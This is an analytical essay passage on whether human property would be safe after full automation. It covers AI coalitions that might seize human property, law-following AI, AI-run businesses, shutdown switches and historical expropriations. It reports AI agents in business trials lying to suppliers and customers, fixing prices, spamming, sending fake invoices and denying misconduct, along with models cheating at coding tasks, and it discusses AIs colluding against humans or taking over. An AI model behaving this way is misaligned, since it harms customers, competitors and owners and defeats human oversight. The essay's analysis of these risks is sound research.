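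Even without an explosion, there might be few independent owners. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any number of copies that work towards the same end as one AI. A thousand copies of a model whose goal is to acquire paperclips have no reason to guard against one another, because the goal is met equally well whichever copy holds the paperclips. If three models ran most of the economy, fear of being the next to lose property would have to deter seizures among three parties instead of millions. Grace likewise argues that if three agents are together as strong as everyone else combined, they will find it much easier to organise a takeover than millions of people would.

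Assadi accepts that property rights would do little against one dominant AI. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 percent if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He thinks a large part of the remaining risk comes from one AI suddenly rising to power.

### AIs that coordinate far better than humans

If AIs could make and keep any agreement, they could agree to rob only humans, and would not need general property rules to protect them from one another. Assadi responds to this objection with bargaining theory, which gives two reasons why even fully rational parties may fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all.

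Private information and commitment problems can make it hard for AIs to cooperate in seizing human property. An AI considering a joint attack needs to know how strong its partner is, but the partner may be unable to prove its strength without revealing how to defeat it. The AIs may also be unable to commit to a division of the property. Suppose two AIs agree to divide the stolen land equally. If the seizure will leave one of them much stronger, it may then demand 80 percent. The other can foresee this and may refuse to take part.

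AIs may have better ways to deal with both problems. They could show each other their source code, but Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so the code would not prove much. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce their agreement. But one party might hide a back door in it, and a less capable party might not know how to inspect it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more from such methods. In If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or oversee the building of a successor that represents them all. Humans could not join in because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

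If AIs could inspect one another's minds, that would weaken Assadi's argument more than greater strength or intelligence would. An owner fears a thief because it cannot be sure whom the thief will rob next. If one AI can verify that another wants to rob only humans, it has no reason to fear for its own property. But the inspection would also have to cover the future, because an AI that is trustworthy today may have different goals after its next round of training, or may hand its property to a successor that nobody has inspected.

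Assadi also argues that a large gap in skill need not lead to robbery. A man who sells ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not take his cart. He told Filan that people share in the forms of cooperation they can understand, provided both sides started out in the same system of property. Filan thought this was good evidence that few differences in ability exclude people from cooperation, but not that none do, because the next great advance in coordination might be as far beyond humans as trade is beyond ants. His best example was an AI that could accurately simulate the others.

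Assadi replied that the advance may never come, that humans may be able to upgrade themselves, or that some AIs may also lack the new ability and fear what happens to those without it. The last reply is the most useful because it does not require humans to keep up, but it only works if the AIs without the ability are strong or useful enough for their fear to matter. The ice cream seller, by contrast, has the protection of courts and police that Amazon does not control.

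### A line between humans and AIs

AIs might also respect one another's property but leave humans out, as Zvi expects. Simon Lermen agrees that AIs might respect one another's claims, much as countries accept international law because war is often worse for them. He sees no reason why the AIs would include humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a human owner to a hen. If a man takes eggs from a hen in his barn, nobody concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. An AI could likewise see another AI take a human's factory without thinking of that AI as a thief. In the model, p would then be close to zero, and owning more property would not make an AI any more careful.

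Filan similarly argued that if it were wise to spare the weak to set a good example for the strong, people who expect superhuman AI should stop killing pigs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. He added that animals cannot negotiate and do not themselves follow a rule against killing. Filan observed that people who work on AI risk are probably vegetarian more often than others, but that most of them are not. Since these people have thought about more powerful minds, this is informal evidence against the idea that foresight alone would make AIs cautious.

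Grace explains that a clear line between two groups makes it easier for the stronger group to conspire against the weaker, because each member can guess whom the others will support without asking them. It also makes the robbery less alarming afterwards, because if no other line is equally obvious, the seizure looks like a special case and a natural place to stop. She concludes that humans would be safer among a wide variety of robots, including mixtures of robot and human, and that having separate laws for humans and robots from the start would be terrible.

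This helps explain why Assadi wants AIs to have property. AIs without rights share a grievance and an obvious enemy, and he mentions slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres. If AIs own property under the same law as humans, he thinks other alliances become at least as natural, including mixed groups of humans and AIs. State laws that exclude AI from the definition of a "person" work against such alliances. They protect humans while human courts hold power, but they also establish the legal distinction that AIs would later need to take human property without setting a precedent against their own.

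Putting humans and AIs under the same law might not stop AIs from singling out human property. Banks already ask who ultimately owns a business, and a register that records which owners are human would let AIs confiscate human shares without touching any others. Human property would be harder to single out if humans and AIs had financial interests in the same assets. Suppose humans own $100 million of land, and various AIs have lent them $40 million against it. AIs that seized the land would have to either cancel the loans, which would cost the lenders $40 million and give them a direct reason to resist, or honour the loans and gain only $60 million. Joint ownership of companies would have a similar effect, but only if AIs could not easily buy out or separate the human part.

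Human behaviour could also weaken the fear of precedent. Assadi told Filan that he would not be at all optimistic about a world in which humans carried out many terrorist attacks on AIs. Other AIs could then see the seizure of human property as punishment for those attacks, and expect to be safe as long as they did not attack anyone.

A partial seizure might frighten other owners much less than a total one. In the first example, taking a tenth of human property would bring the coalition 1 percent of all wealth, so about a 1.1 percent chance of losing everything would deter it. But AIs might see even less risk than that in a one-time transfer of unused human land, especially if humans received some compensation. Assadi argues mainly against total seizure. He expects some owners to lose property in future wars and revolutions, and he accepts that humans might get less than they were supposed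 to.

Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that one seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. If 100 such AIs acted independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 39 percent. With 500, it would be about 92 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. More independent AIs would then make a first theft more likely, but would also leave more owners with a reason to stop the thief.

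## Who would enforce a human owner's claim

Trade and fear of setting a precedent protect human property only while AIs find it worthwhile to leave it alone. Today, courts and police protect owners even when others see no advantage in respecting their claims. After full automation, such enforcement could come from AIs that obey the law or from a state that humans still control.

### AIs that follow a published specification

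AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to match. Scott Alexander's scenario in which property survives, from the discussion under *On Owning Galaxies*, depends on this practice. He expects companies to keep telling their models to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board, much as a manager would instruct a good remote worker. He expects the board to include the government once officials realise what is at stake for national security. He doubts that companies will have time to change this approach between building an AI as good as a remote worker and building a superintelligence.

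If Alexander is right, a superintelligence will respect human property because it obeys the law, and the law already protects that property. Nobody has to persuade the AI that it should. Alexander contrasts this with an AI that pursues the moral good and might therefore redistribute all wealth. He thinks companies are not trying to build such an AI and have no reason to start.

Critics objected that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that the models have not really adopted their specs. Another commenter replied that developers reward this cheating by mistake during training, and that models otherwise follow their specs fairly well. Alexander conceded that no existing method works in every situation, but thinks companies may yet get this one to work.

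Lermen doubts that AI systems will uphold property rights. Developers train a model mostly on the kinds of requests a chatbot receives. A model could handle all of these well and still behave differently once it had a real chance to escape or take over. Lermen also thinks the idea that AIs will uphold property rights contradicts OpenAI's Model Spec, in which OpenAI told models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so the wording may have changed, but it still matters to owners that an AI that refuses to steal will not necessarily stop others from stealing. If one AI in a thousand is willing to seize a factory and does so, the owner does not get it back just because the other 999 behave well. Police and courts still have to act, though they could use law-abiding AIs to do so.

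### Whose instructions the AI follows

Lermen gives the example of a chief executive who has made his company's AI loyal to him personally. Lermen finds it hard to imagine the executive stepping down when the board points out its legal right to remove him. The board would do no better if the AI were loyal to nobody and the directors showed it a piece of paper stating that they controlled it.

Alexander answered that an executive would find it very hard to get into this position. The executive would have to replace the staff who train the AI's behaviour with people who were both loyal and extremely competent. The new staff would need months to retrain every important model, and nobody could be allowed to alert the government in that time. The company would also need such a large lead that no competitor or country could respond. Alexander noted that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams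 had criticised their chief executive, quit and founded competitors.

This defence depends on how many people have to keep quiet. If a plot needs 50 employees and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent. If AIs have taken over most of the work and the plot needs only ten employees, the chance rises to about 60 percent. Alexander thinks such a plot would require implausible assumptions about who has access to what. One critic replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Another suggested that a company as a whole might align its AI with its own interests against everyone else's, without any employee having to betray the company.

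Even without a plot, engineers and executives write the AI's spec, not shareholders. If AI improved very quickly, most shareholders would have no way to influence its values in time, and they would keep their property only if the people who shaped those values allowed it. Some participants in the dispute thought that a small group in control of a superintelligence might divide the spoils by shareholding, because shares are an obvious focal point. Lermen's supporters thought the conspirators would more naturally take equal portions, since many of the largest shareholders would be outside the group. Alexander replies that no small group could manage alone. It would need help from parts of government and business, and people who are already rich have good reasons to make sure money still matters.

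The objection has less force if the AI obeys the law, because company law gives shareholders their rights regardless of who wrote the AI's spec. But those rights may be weaker than shareholders assume. *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* (Davis, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's special voting shares let him choose the directors who oversee him, while other shareholders cannot remove him. In a company like that, an AI that fully obeyed the law would side with the chief executive.

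### A legal duty to obey the law

Companies can rewrite their specs whenever they like, so *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments require AI agents to obey the law, at least where the stakes are high. The proposal covers agents that can do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but would refuse to follow illegal orders or to carry out legal orders by illegal means. It would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

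Earlier proposals of this kind usually required programmers to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because models can read statutes and court decisions, reason about them and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

Modern law addresses its commands to humans, even when a company or government has to comply. O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties directly on AI agents. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies its central innovation as giving AIs legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Spanish law has a possible parallel in *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality). The proposal is therefore compatible in principle with state laws that deny AI personhood. A legislature might still have to reword some offences, because a statute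 that forbids a "person" to steal may not cover an AI if the state's code says an AI is not a person.

More than 40 scholars met at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give several reasons to prefer law to moral values as a limit on what AIs may do. Elected legislatures make laws, so laws have more legitimacy than a company's ethical views. Laws also come from a known set of sources and tend to be more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disagreements about them. These advantages help an owner because a land register can settle who owns a field, even though people will probably never agree on who deserves it.

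The case for having AIs refuse illegal orders is strongest for those that work for governments. If an official ordered the army to occupy a factory without legal authority, human soldiers might refuse because they feared prison or thought the order was wrong. An AI that simply did what its superior wanted would have neither reason to refuse. The owner could sue afterwards, but immunity rules often protect officials and the state. An AI soldier that refused illegal orders would prevent the seizure.

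Participants at the workshop also raised problems. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and some rules do little harm only because officials seldom enforce them. So an AI probably should not obey every law perfectly, but then someone has to decide which ones it may bend. It also needs a way to interpret the law. Suppose the law lets a company buy out its minority shareholders at "fair value". If one reading gives $100 a share and another gives $10, the company's AI could choose the $10 reading and conclude that it was obeying the law. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which works well as long as human judges can still check the valuation.

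Law-following AI has two further limits that matter more to owners. Developers do not yet know how to make an AI reliably do what its user intends, and making one reliably obey the law is no easier. Even a law-following AI would protect property only from illegal seizure. If a legislature cancelled an owner's shares by a valid statute, the AI would help carry it out, and if AIs could vote, they might pass such a statute themselves.

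### How models behaved when they ran businesses

Several trials in 2025 and 2026 tested what models do when breaking a rule would be profitable. Many came from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Inc., Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached $5,478. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra $15,515.

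Some of the profitable models cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers, and to customers about refunds. Futurism reported that in a version of the test with competing machines, the model sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

Misconduct fluctuated over the next few models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped most of this behaviour and fixed prices less often, but also earned less. Honesty may not have caused the lower earnings, because at its highest setting the model reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which could easily hurt a business. The misconduct returned in the following model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it invented a cheaper competing quote to bargain with a supplier and planned to make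 a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest among three models, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

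Models have done much worse with real money. Anthropic's office shop did improve in its second phase, after the company gave the shopkeeping model better tools and a second AI as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Wall Street Journal reporters talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts.

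In April 2026 Andon Labs put Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity, the permits and the hiring. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that by May Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Start-up costs explain part of the early loss, but Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that in November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

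The worst behaviour with real money came from models with few restrictions. Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a phone app business and told it to grow the business as much as possible. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model lied, sent spam and lost $447 in 24 hours, gaining five users and no revenue. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. After email providers blocked its spam, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs voided. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them.

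Andon Labs set stricter rules for a trial it published on 5 December 2026. The rules, listed in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show an average loss of $89 for GPT, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. GPT came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent so little. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales.

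Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so these losses are weak evidence of how models would do over several years. The misconduct is more informative. Most of it hurt customers, suppliers and competitors, and was meant to benefit the company that had supplied the money. A human owner is the client of only one or two AIs, so loyalty to clients doesn't protect her from other people's AIs. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to refuse to break the law for their clients.

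A model may also cheat in a simulation because no real person gets hurt, although the fake invoices went to real people. Even an AI manager that obeys the law in 99.9 percent of the cases where breaking it would be profitable has about a 63 percent chance of breaking it at least once a year if it faces 1,000 such cases annually. Courts can deal with violations at that rate if somebody notices them and a government still wants to punish them.

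### Why governments might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments look after people partly because they depend on them. Workers produce the output that governments tax, officials carry out policy, and soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AIs take over these roles, governments have less to lose by neglecting people. This can happen without a coup or a power-seeking AI, because each ministry or army that automates gets cheaper and better service, and a country that refuses falls behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they also become more likely to lose it in others, for example when automated companies use their profits to shape legislation.

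Suppose a government raises $1 trillion a year, $600 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike would cost it at least 60 percent of its revenue. After automation, the government raises $10 trillion a year from taxes on capital and only $100 billion from taxes on wages, so the same strike would cost it about 1 percent of its revenue.

Owning capital does not restore this leverage, because a government that wants a factory's income can take the factory. The owner's refusal to pay tax matters only if she can hide the factory, move it abroad or stop it from working.

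Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about democracy. They start from a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. Suppose a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, would destroy a fifth of all output, and would give the poor half of the rest. The poor can expect 12 percent of output from a revolt, so a permanent transfer of 15 percent would satisfy them. But if a revolt is possible only one year in five, the rich could pay in that year and stop in the other four. The poor would then get 3 percent on average, so they would do better to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves the problem because the rich cannot easily take it back when the danger has passed.

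If a robotic army cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 1 percent, revolting is worth only 0.4 percent of output, and the rich have little reason to offer anything. Goldstein and Salib answer that nobody knows whether revolts will become less likely. Although better surveillance would help governments, cheap and powerful weapons could help citizens. AIs with their own goals and little wealth might also join humans in demanding transfers. This would help poor humans more than human owners of capital, who might have to pay for the transfers.

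Elections give politicians a reason to serve voters, whether or not those voters work. A leader with $1 trillion to spend could pay each of 1,000 generals $1 billion for their support. Paying 51 million voters would give them less than $20,000 each, so the leader may do better to spend the money on something everybody can use at once, such as courts that protect property. This holds as long as losing an election removes a leader from office. When the army consists of machines, removal depends on whether the machines obey the constitution or the leader, so democratic control may itself require law-following AI.

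### Power to destroy and support for people who do not work

Trammell and Patel accept that people will lose the power that comes from being needed for production. They think it would be hopeless to steer technology so that human labour stays scarce forever. But they argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which people could keep after their labour has lost its value. They compare this power to fitness, which used to be a by-product of physical work and now comes from going to the gym. A society could likewise deliberately give its members enough power to demand a say in its laws.

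Trammell and Patel give an unpleasant example in which a worker who has lost his job threatens to release a virus unless rich people pay him $100,000 a year. They note that the law forbids such blackmail, and that this fact is political rather than technological. They hope for a form of shared power that falls well short of the ability to threaten catastrophe.

The power to destroy can help an owner of capital deter others from seizing her property, but it also lets other people threaten that property. It is also dangerous for very many people to have this power, even if almost all of them are peaceful. If 100 million people could each destroy $1 billion of property, and one in a million did so each year, the damage would be $100 billion a year.

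People might not need any threat to have their claims honoured. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would prevent these transfers from continuing indefinitely. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes today, the others' taxes fund the legal system that forces him to pay, and each of them complies because the same system would punish them too.

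Rich countries support pensioners and people who have never been able to work, which is good evidence that governments do not abandon people as soon as they stop working. Pensions are the weaker evidence, because most pensioners used to work, many have working children, and today's workers expect to be old themselves. However, the people who receive either kind of support are a minority in a society that still depends on human workers, voters and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue are closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some of them pay their citizens generous benefits while giving them very little political power. This suggests that payments can continue even when citizens have little leverage, but it does not show what would happen if rulers changed their minds.

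### From philanthropy to owners' switches

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing the income from machines by how much control each gives people over the machines. Their scale runs from philanthropy, which gives no control, to shares in machines that the owner can physically stop. A basic income, a state investment fund and individually owned shares fall in between, in that order. Suppose a woman who cannot earn a wage receives $20,000 a year under each arrangement, and then the payments end.

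**Philanthropy.** The owners of robots might pay everyone else because each owner values the other owners' cooperation, and those owners happen to expect the payments. If the payments stopped, the woman could appeal to the owners' conscience or embarrass them in public, but she would have no legal claim. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. They include it because a state that taxes the rich also depends on the rich continuing to cooperate.

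Under a universal basic income, the government taxes companies or their owners and pays everyone cash. If the payments stopped, the woman could vote for a party that promised to restore them, or sue if a statute still entitled her to them. Neither would help much if the companies had moved abroad and the government could no longer tax them. Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, would leave her in a similar position, though she might already be living in the housing.

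With a **sovereign wealth fund**, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, as Alaska's fund does. (Norway's pays for public services.) The fund receives its dividends wherever a company moves, and it can vote on how the company behaves. The woman still depends on the government to pass the money on. If it stops, she can again only vote or sue, but a new government could resume payments without passing a new tax, provided the old one had not sold the shares.

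Under universal basic capital, the government gives each citizen shares of her own, perhaps in an index fund or in AI companies. A hostile government could not stop her dividends by cutting its budget, because the money does not pass through the government. If a company stopped paying, she could vote against its directors, sue or sell. Her vote would count for very little, so millions of small shareholders might have less influence than one large public fund that used its votes aggressively. Their influence also depends on the type of share, since some shares carry no vote and others could let a minority veto changes. Many versions of the proposal would restrict sales to keep people from losing their capital in bad bargains, but that would also stop her from selling when the dividends stopped.

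In the most extreme version of human control that Trammell and Ho describe, each citizen legally owns some valuable equipment and has a device that can direct it, shut it down or destroy it. If the payments stopped, the owner could stop the machine, much as workers stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that switches able to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They use the idea to show how far control could go.

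The steps protect her against different failures:

| Arrangement | If companies move abroad | If the government stops paying | If courts no longer enforce shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Income depends on donors | Income depends on donors | Income depends on donors |
| Basic income | Income at risk | Income stops | Income at risk |
| Sovereign fund | Income continues | Income stops | Income at risk |
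| Basic capital | Income continues | Income continues | Income at risk |
| Basic capital with switches | Income continues | Income continues | Owner can stop the machine |

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out control, even though people could use a basic income to buy shares or a family farm. People used to wages and reliable governments may save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from a few rich people with armies of drones, much as America's founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect even people without guns from oppression. And a government could probably install switches more cheaply than millions of small shareholders could.

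An owner who has a switch to shut down her machine can credibly threaten to use it. Suppose the woman's machine earns a company $100,000 a year, from which she should receive $20,000. If the company stops paying her, she loses nothing by shutting the machine down, while the company loses $100,000 a year, so it does better to pay her. But if the company can replace the machine for $50,000 with one that has no switch, it saves her $20,000 a year and recovers the cost in two and a half years. If the replacement cost $500,000, recovering the cost would take 25 years.

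Switches could also deter AIs from seizing human property. In the earlier example, humans owned 40 percent of all wealth and a fight would cost the AIs 2 percent of it, so deterring them would take at least a 63 percent chance that they would later lose everything. If humans could use switches to disable machines worth half of what humans own, a fight would cost at least 20 percent of all wealth, and a 33 percent chance would be enough. This assumes that the AIs cannot disable the switches first, which is a strong assumption because they maintain the machines and understand them better than the owners do.

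Accidents would also be a problem. With 300 million switches, if one in 10,000 went off by mistake each year, there would be 30,000 stoppages. A security flaw shared by all the switches could let a hacker stop every machine at once. Switches that pause a machine are therefore much safer than switches that destroy it, although a company that has seized a paused machine has more time to find a way around the switch.

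Economic growth would also weaken owners' ability to enforce their claims with shutdown switches. If the stock of machines doubled every year and no new machines had switches, those with switches would make up about 3 percent of the total after five years. Their owners could then stop so little production that companies might hardly notice. To prevent this, a government would have to require switches on new machines and keep distributing those machines to citizens. It would have to do this while the people who wanted the switches still had influence over it.

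## When owners have been dispossessed, and how long property lasts

Nobody has yet tried to protect property with shutdown switches or law-abiding AIs, but rulers have often been strong enough to take a weaker group's property, and some have held back. Lermen thinks people with a lot of property and little power will probably lose the property, and asks why the Spanish would not have taken the Aztecs' gold. Zvi likewise thinks rich but powerless groups have commonly lost their wealth. Assadi replies that total seizure is rarer than people think, usually hurts the takers, and mostly happens between groups that don't share a legal system.

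Three features of each case help test these views: how large the gap in power was, whether both sides lived under one legal system, and whether the takers suffered as a result.

### What seizure cost the Bolsheviks

Assadi's main example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online dates it from the winter of 1917–18 to March 1921. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that Russia would be "the greatest state in the world" within six months. Assadi told Filan that industrial output instead fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population.

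Economic historians broadly confirm this. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russian national income for each year from 1913 to 1928, using production records for nine farm products and sixty industrial ones. Their estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union imply these changes:

| | 1913 to 1917 | 1917 to 1921 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
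| Large-scale industry | −27% | −78% | −84% |
| Small-scale industry | −22% | −37% | −51% |
| Agriculture | −20% | −44% | −55% |
| National income | −18% | −54% | −62% |

Assadi's figure for industry is about right, since large and small industry together fell by 74 percent. His figures for grain and wages may be too low. Markevich and Harrison cite an estimate that money wages fell to 4 percent of their pre-war value, though workers also lived on barter and stored goods. But almost a third of the fall in national income had happened by 1917, mostly before the Bolsheviks took power.

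The Bolsheviks were also fighting a civil war, so confiscation did not cause all of the decline. Markevich and Harrison still think it did more damage than the fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, the year the Bolsheviks nationalised it and before the heaviest fighting. That year large factories lost 57 percent of their output, while small workshops, most of them still private, lost only 6 percent. The comparison isn't clean, because large factories also depended more on railways, imported parts and army orders, and the war with Germany had just ended.

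The economic damage from expropriation did not protect the owners. In 1921 the Bolsheviks allowed private trade and small private industry again, and by 1925 most sectors were back at their 1913 output, according to 1914-1918-online. But the state kept the large factories, and their former shareholders never got them back. The prospect of economic damage deters a government from expropriating only if it expects that damage, and Lenin expected the economy to improve.

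Taking property also disrupts production more when the owners do the work. The Bolsheviks took factories from the people who ran them and grain from the people who grew it, so peasants stopped growing more than they needed. After full automation, human shareholders would not be running anything, so AIs could take their shares without losing any managers.

Japanese landlords after the Second World War are a closer parallel. Between 1947 and 1950, under American occupation, Japan's government bought about a third of the country's farmland and sold it to the tenants who worked it. The prices were fixed before severe inflation, so most landlords received almost nothing in real terms. Landlords who lived elsewhere lost all the land they rented out, while those who lived in the village could usually keep about a hectare of it. Farm output did not collapse, and it rose in the following decade. The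 tenants already knew how to farm and now had more reason to do it well. Other owners had little cause for alarm because the law applied only to farm landlords.

### Conquerors who needed local owners

The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold and tortured the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, to find more. But Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel received the town of Tacuba and its tribute, and Mexican governments were still paying pensions to Moctezuma's descendants in the early 1930s.

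Cortés had about a thousand Spaniards when he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, and he depended on tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala. Afterwards the Spanish needed nobles whom local people would obey, because land, unlike gold, brought in nothing unless people worked it and somebody collected the tribute. This gave the nobles bargaining power that most ordinary Mexicans lacked. Epidemics killed a large majority of ordinary Mexicans over the following century, and Spanish settlers took over much of the empty land.

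The Mongols reached a similar conclusion in northern China. In a story Assadi tells, they considered killing the population and turning the land into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

Britain also left much of India to its existing rulers. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the territory. A century earlier, the East India Company had been taking over such states, often when a ruler died without a natural heir. These annexations helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. Britain recognized this and stopped annexing states, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to take no more territory. This is probably the best historical example of the restraint that Assadi hopes for, although it depended on the princes having soldiers and loyal subjects whom Britain needed.

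Independent India needed the princes much less. Its army took over Hyderabad in 1948. The new constitution guaranteed yearly payments to the princes who had joined peacefully, but Parliament abolished those payments in 1971.

### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

In 1792 Thomas Jefferson warned that fighting an Indian war for the sake of a few illegal settlers would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". The United States had only a tiny army, and several Indian nations could have defeated it. Jefferson later hoped that Indians would give up hunting for modern farming, which would require perhaps a tenth of their land, and trade the rest to the government for ploughs and training. Assadi described this to Filan as a half-forced sale that was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He compares this policy favourably with what followed, but it would still have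 taken most of the owners' land.

The Cherokee did what Jefferson wanted, and by the late 1820s they had a constitution, a two-chamber legislature, a newspaper, mills and roads. *Cherokee Removal* argues that this progress made white settlers more determined to remove them, because it showed that the Cherokee meant to stay. Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in 1829.

The Cherokee also used American courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia gave the land away to its own citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty that their government rejected. Three years later the army forced most of those who remained to move west.

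The treaty paid $5 million for 7,882,240 acres, or about 63 cents an acre, according to a summary by profleroy (2018). At the federal government's minimum price for public land, $1.25 an acre, the land would have sold for almost $10 million, though some of it was mountainous and might not have sold at that price. *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates that the unpaid value of the land was the Cherokee's largest economic loss, followed by lost farm output. As a share of one year's national output, removal cost the Cherokee more than any major war has cost Americans.

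Assadi thinks the removal was a mistake even for selfish American interests, because other Indian nations learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises a count of treaties and battles with Indians by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but there were more battles than treaties over the next three decades.

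This timing fits Assadi's account, but Anderson and McChesney have another explanation. Until the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who tried to take land by force generally fought themselves, perhaps with help from a local militia. Afterwards there was a standing army. Suppose settlers want land worth $100,000 to them, which they can buy for $50,000 or take in a war that costs $80,000. If they pay for the war themselves, they gain $20,000 by fighting and $50,000 by buying, so they buy. If taxpayers elsewhere pay all but $5,000 of the cost, the settlers gain $95,000 by fighting.

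Gregg and Wishart found that American taxpayers bore about 44 percent of the total social cost of the Cherokee removal, while the land went to Georgians and other settlers. A seizure can therefore happen even when it costs the takers' society as a whole more than it gains. This could also happen with AIs if one group of them gained human property and the others paid for the fighting.

Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to explain away. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people lived in small bands with far simpler tools than the British settlers who arrived in 1803. He thinks negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no government. That is too strong, since a British agent, George Augustus Robinson, talked many of the last free bands into leaving the mainland of Tasmania in the early 1830s, apparently by promising that they could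 return, a promise the colony broke. By then war and disease had reduced a population of several thousand to a few hundred, and most of those Robinson moved to Flinders Island died there.

Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 settlers, and in 1830 the colony sent about 2,000 men across the island in a line and captured only two people. But the settlers gained nearly all of the land, much of it good sheep pasture. Assadi calls this the most plausible example of a total seizure that clearly benefited those who carried it out. Aboriginal Tasmanians have many descendants today, although he describes the group as nearly extinct. In 1995 the state's parliament returned a few pieces of land.

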